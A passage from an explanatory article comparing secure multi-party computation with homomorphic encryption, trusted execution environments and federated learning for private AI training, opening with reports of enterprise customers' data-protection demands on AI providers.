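Demand for data protection is also growing. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after a change in its data retention policy. In the same month, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic announced that business customers would be able to keep stored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Large customers can evidently put pressure on providers. So far, providers have responded with TEEs and better control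 over storage. Both let providers keep the model on their own machines without a second party.

### Where MPC's trust model fits best

For one customer and one provider, homomorphic encryption (HE) would be a strong competitor to MPC even if MPC had no overhead. With HE, the provider keeps its weights, the customer keeps the decryption key, and neither needs a third party's help or has to stay connected during the computation. MPC would be preferable mainly if it remained faster than HE.

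MPC fits better when several organisations own the data. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model on their combined records. With ordinary HE, they would all have to encrypt under the same key, and whichever hospital held that key could read everyone's records. They could split the key so that decrypting the result required all three, but that is a form of MPC. With TEEs, they would have to agree on a chip maker and on who keeps the machine. Such an agreement could be difficult for agencies of rival governments, and chips such as KORD would also require it. Federated learning would work if all three are allowed to see the finished model and the sum of their changes at each step, but not if the model belongs to someone else.

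In MPC, the hospitals can be the parties themselves. If the protocol tolerates collusion among all but one of them, each hospital's records stay secret as long as its own machine is secure. No hospital can query the combined records alone, so they must all agree on what to compute. A TEE can also enforce this rule, but only while its hardware and code remain secure.
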